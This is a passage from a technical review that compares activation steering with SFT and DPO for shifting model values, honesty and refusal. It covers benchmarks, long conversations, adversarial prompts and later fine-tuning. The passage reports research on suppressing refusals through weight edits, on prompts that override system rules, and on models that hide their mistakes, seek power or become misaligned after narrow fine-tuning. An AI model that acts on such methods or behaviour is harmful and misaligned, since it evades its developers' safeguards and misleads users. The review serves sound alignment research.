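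SteeringSafety has no fine-tuned baseline. Training can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. In CapTrack, DPO on legal data made the Llama models 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that SFT on ordinary data can weaken a model's defences against toxicity and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make it more sycophantic.

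### Three methods on the same value descriptions

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken one human value at a time in a model, using SFT, DPO and steering. They applied all three methods to the same 594 statements about ten values, such as achievement, security and conformity. One statement is "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them."

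For SFT, the statements were turned into survey questions, and a LoRA adapter was trained to rate the target value 1 out of 6 and give every other value its original rating. For DPO and steering, each statement was paired with one expressing an opposing view. The DPO model was trained to prefer the opposing statement for the target value and the original statement for all other values. The steering vector was a mean difference computed from the target value's pairs alone.

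The test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. The gain is positive when the model's verdict moves towards the verdict expected of someone who cares less about the target value.

| Method | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
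| Steering the residual stream | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

SFT clearly had the best averages, but its results were uneven across values. More than half of Qwen's gain came from one value, security, on which SFT scored 60.66. On conformity, SFT failed with all three models until Nie and colleagues rewrote the training statements to describe actions instead of restraint.

The steering baseline may also have been weak. Nie and colleagues describe searching for the best layer but not the best strength, and a vector that is too weak would produce near-zero gains like these.

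They measured shifts in the other values only for SFT. On new survey questions, with ratings from 1 to 6:

| Model | Average fall in the target value | Average change in the other values |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 2.26 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.57 | 0.18 |

The other values moved 7% to 23% as far as the target did. Most of the SFT training examples directly helped limit this spillover by training the model to leave those values unchanged. The steering vector had no comparable constraint, so it might have caused more spillover at a strength high enough to work, but the study didn't test this.

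General ability fell slightly after SFT. MMLU scores fell by 2.3 points for Falcon and about 1.4 for the other two models, and GSM8K scores fell by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Nie and colleagues counted a GSM8K answer as correct if the final number matched, whatever its format. Because the models were trained to reply with a single digit, this scoring could hide a loss in their ability to follow format instructions.

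Some changes in behaviour also did not show up in the survey ratings. Nie and colleagues ran several of the fine-tuned models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records harmful and power-seeking choices. Training Llama to give power a low rating raised its power score in the games by 5.45. Training the models to rate achievement lower reduced their game scores, as intended, and also reduced their ethical violations, which the training had not targeted.

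## Whether the behaviour lasts

A change in behaviour can fail to last in four ways. It may not appear on new kinds of input, it may fade over a long answer or conversation, a prompt may override it, or later training may remove it. Some of the differences between steering and training follow directly from how each method works.

| Situation | Steering | SFT or DPO |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Code still adds the vector, but later layers may respond to it differently | The changed weights still apply, but their effect depends on the input |
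| Long outputs | Code keeps editing activations, and the effects of earlier edits stay in memory | The changed weights compute every token |
| Opposing prompts | A prompt can't remove the vector, but it changes the activations that the vector is added to | A prompt can't change the weights, but it changes the activations that they act on |
| Further training | The vector stays the same, but the model around it changes | Training can overwrite the change |

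Anyone who controls the steering code can restore the original behaviour by switching it off. Undoing SFT or DPO requires a copy of the original weights or of the LoRA matrices.

### New kinds of input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how much a steering vector's effect varies between examples. They built CAA vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-14B-chat. The effects varied widely, and on a substantial share of examples the vector made the target behaviour less likely.

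An average can hide such reversals. If a vector raises the log-odds of the target answer by 2 on three quarters of the questions and lowers them by 2 on the rest, the average gain is 1. No reversal can occur in the earlier worked example, because the rest of the model only adds two coordinates. Real models have non-linear layers after the edit, so the same addition can raise the log-odds on some prompts and lower them on others.

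Part of the variation came from the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Balancing the data did not solve the problem. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the dataset matters more than the model.

Steering vectors that worked on their original data often worked reasonably well in new settings too. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the old and new settings. Tan and colleagues point out that this is a problem, because people often want steering to produce something the model doesn't normally do.

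In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering under conditions closer to real use. They used held-out data to choose one steering strength for each method and kept it for every later test, since a developer can't retune a vector for each new prompt. The table shows their CAA results for refusal, measured as the average probability of the target answer to two-option questions.

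| Condition | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steering | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Vector built from 10% of the data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Prompt assigns the model a role | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Options labelled 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Prompt imposes a fixed rule | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
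| Question in encoded text | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Cutting the data by 90% made almost no difference, which adds to the earlier evidence that averaged vectors need few examples. New labels and roles had mixed effects. The fixed rule lowered the score in three of the four models, and encoding the question brought every score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Ding and colleagues interpret the last result as brittleness in steering, but models of this size may have been unable to read the encoded questions. The results don't include scores for the unsteered models under the same conditions, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. Without those scores, it is also unclear whether the rise to 0.86 in Llama-2-13B came from the vector or mostly from the role prompt.

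The benchmark also gives each method a pass or fail on three tests:

- **Control:** the target probability must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, with limits on accuracy and variation.
- **General ability:** average accuracy on unrelated tasks may fall by at most two percentage points.
- **Robustness:** in the worst condition, the method must keep 80% of its normal score.

On refusal, CAA and a classifier-based vector both failed the control test on all four models. CAA passed the ability test on every model, but the classifier vector passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test.

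That pass doesn't mean much. Gemma's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which counts as keeping 83% even though 0.48 is no better than guessing. Any method that starts at 0.625 or below can fall to chance, 0.5, and still pass, while one that starts at 0.77, as CAA did on Llama-2-7B, would fail if it fell to 0.5.

The hallucination results also seem to contain an error. For Llama-2-7B, each score before any stress is identical to the corresponding corrigibility score, for the unsteered model and all four steering methods. One vector's score supposedly rises from 0.36 to 0.70 when the vector is built from a tenth of the data. The large losses reported for that model on hallucination are therefore unreliable.

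FaithSteer-BENCH is good evidence that a steering vector's effect depends on the prompt around it, but it doesn't test fine-tuned models. The nearest comparison with fine-tuning is Maraia and colleagues' test of reasoning in other languages, where steering and SFT transferred about equally well. MAT-Steer's FaithEval result can't be used as evidence until it is clear which answers counted as correct.

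### Long answers and conversations

The effect of steering can build up over a long output. Later tokens attend to keys and values that the model computed from edited activations, and their own activations are then edited too. A steering strength that works for a short reply may therefore be too high after several thousand tokens.

*VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models, makes edits less often, adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer. Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, so the effect didn't fade. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, did not do this. This is good evidence that the effect of occasional edits can last through a long answer, though expressions of doubt are a narrow target.

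More frequent editing seems riskier. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested five AxBench concepts in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and included the concept. CCS is the paper's own steering method.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply | Share of the first score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% | 86% |
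| System prompt | 91% | 71% | 78% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% | 71% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% | 28% |

CAA failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. The system prompt failed because replies drifted away from the concept, though they stayed fluent. With CCS, the concept appeared slightly more often by the end, but the replies became less fluent.

Every steering method used settings chosen for how well they worked on the first reply, which probably hurt CAA. At a lower strength, CAA might have scored worse at first but lasted longer. Five concepts are too few to establish that CCS generally lasts better than a prompt.

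*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Niklas Herbster and colleagues, compares a fixed vector with two gated rules in longer conversations. All three rules use the position ρ of an activation along the steering vector and a boundary m between desired and undesired activations:

- SwFC adds the same vector to every token.
- StTP moves tokens on the undesired side to a target position and leaves the rest alone.
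- StMP adds 2α(m − ρ) to the position of tokens on the undesired side, where α is the strength.

With StMP, the size of the edit depends on how far a token is from the boundary. If m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −1 moves to 1, while a token at −0.1 moves only to 0.1.

On Llama-3.3-70B, all three rules kept the model compassionate over ten turns, despite a system prompt that told it to be dismissive. But SwFC gradually made the text less coherent. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with SwFC but stayed stable with StMP. In a separate five-turn test of honesty, all three rules kept the replies coherent, although SwFC again caused the most repetition. Gating therefore seems to help most when small losses of coherence have time to accumulate.

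Steering can also have an effect after it stops. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering at the start of a response influenced the format of the final answer, even though the model's reasoning came in between. Switching off a vector mid-conversation therefore doesn't fully restore the original model's behaviour, because the earlier text and its stored keys and values remain. A new conversation would be unaffected.

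None of these long-output tests includes a fine-tuned model, so they can't show whether steering lasts longer than SFT or DPO.

### Prompts that push the other way

Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did when no one tried to defeat the suppression. They then tested 20 rules of the kind developers put in system prompts, using user messages that pushed the model to break the rules. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the model obeyed the rule, how well it followed the rest of the request and how fluently it wrote.

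| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Written instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector trained with the SFT loss | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The RePS vector scored about twice as high as the better prompt on the 12B model and 2.7 times as high on the 27B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to attack in this way because they follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore the system prompt. Steering with a vector doesn't depend on which of two written instructions the model follows.

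The RePS vector's advantage over prompting was smaller in a second test, which used much longer opposing prompts on the 12B model. The vector again did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model tended to reveal the instruction's contents when it came after the message.

These tests are strong evidence that a steering vector can keep working under some prompts that override a written instruction. They include no LoRA or fully fine-tuned model, so they don't show that steering holds up better than fine-tuning under those prompts. Training can also make behaviour harder to override, as it did for the Pythia model that Castillo and colleagues trained on steered conversations.

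The result also depends on which tokens the developer steers. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes. The model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty with this prompt and 93 with an honest one. Steering every token, including those in the prompt, raised the score from 24 to between 62 and 77, depending on the rule. Steering only the reply raised it to between 38 and 42.

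The same pattern appeared in Qwen3.6-27B, probably because steering the prompt's tokens weakens the harmful instruction before the model starts to write. If so, an opposing prompt may more easily overcome methods such as CAA, which don't steer the tokens of the user's prompt.

### Further training

A steering vector is stored separately from the model, so fine-tuning can't change it. It could still stop working if fine-tuning changed what the same direction does in later layers.

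Herbster and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial data. That training also made the model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They steered the fine-tuned model with the original model's honesty vector, without recomputing anything. The table gives honesty scores on MASK.

| Model | No steering | StTP | StMP |
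|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

(In the fine-tuning experiment itself, the original model scored 56.3% without steering.)

The steered scores fell by only 1.8 and 0.9 points after fine-tuning, so the old vector worked almost as well on the new model. It worked less well against the wider misbehaviour. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP.

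StTP scores higher on honesty than StMP but also does more damage. It lowered the original model's MMLU score by about 16 points, while StMP lowered it by only about 3. The study has no such checks for the fine-tuned model, where the damage could be larger or smaller.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering may be more robust to fine-tuning than safety SFT. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't train a model to be honest and then put it through the same financial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was also narrow, and a long round of general training might change the model enough to require a new steering vector.

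Steering is less likely to last when developers write it into the weights and then train the model further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal and the other shortened replies. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data, using either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table gives averages over the five models.

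| Stage | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After the edit and SFT | 61% | 68.6 |
| After the edit and RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

SFT removed 69% of the effect on refusal, even though only about 0.1% of its training examples were refusals. The effect on length remained in full in the three Llama models, but disappeared mostly in Qwen3-14B and completely in SOLAR-10.7B. RLHF preserved both effects well, but it used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF generally preserves them better than SFT.

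On average, training reversed only 0.4% of the change the edit had made along the steering direction. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered their old behaviour by working around the edit. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't replace testing the behaviour again.

The honesty vector may have done so much better because it was added after training rather than before. When an edit is already in the weights, it affects the training loss, and gradient descent can offset its effects. A vector added only after training doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent gets no signal to counteract it. The two studies also differ in their models, behaviours and training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

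Behaviour learned through SFT or DPO faces the same risk as an edit to the weights, as the drop in Llama's refusals in CapTrack shows. None of these studies can rank steering, SFT and DPO, because none produces the same behaviour with all three and then gives the resulting models the same further training.

### Training a vector into the weights

A developer can build steering into the model by adding a constant vector to a bias term, as Li and colleagues did with ITI. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) instead trains the model to produce activations that already point along the vector.

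Ackerman computed an honesty vector for Llama-2-13B-chat from true and false statements, then fine-tuned some of the attention weights. The main part of the loss is:

L = 0.5 · (1 − cos(h, v))/2

Here h is the activation at a chosen token and v is the vector. The loss is zero when they point the same way, 0.25 when they are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are opposite. A second, weaker term, the ordinary SFT loss on the correct answer letter, helps keep the output from degenerating.

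In the earlier worked example, v is (1, 2). The activation (0.2, −1.2), which gave a true answer a probability of 0.27, has a loss of 0.45. The activation (0.25, 1.0), which already favoured the true answer, has a loss of 0.006. Training therefore focuses on the activations that point the wrong way, whereas adding a fixed vector shifts both by the same amount.

Representation tuning significantly improved accuracy on two-option TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, while ordinary steering had little effect. Ackerman also tested written replies to 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each reply with one from the original model.

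| Method | Ambiguous questions: more honest than the original | Less honest | Reasons to lie: more honest | Less honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 60% | 20% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| SFT on answer letters | 30% | 30% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| Representation tuning | 65% | 15% | 71.4% | 19.1% |

(The remaining comparisons were ties.)

Representation tuning was significantly better than SFT, but its lead over steering could be due to chance. When Sonnet compared the two directly, it rated the representation-tuned model more honest in 51% of cases and the steered model more honest in 27% (p = 0.13). As in the CAA sycophancy test, the SFT baseline was trained only on answer letters. SFT on honest written replies would have been a stronger baseline.

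The tuned model needs no steering code, so its behaviour remains when someone copies or shares the weights. However, the developer can no longer adjust the strength of the behaviour for each request, and needs the old weights to restore the original behaviour. Ackerman found that the tuned models predicted Wikipedia text no worse than the original, but they seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Ackerman didn't test further training, and the results of Glass and colleagues suggest that it could remove the effect of a vector trained into the weights.
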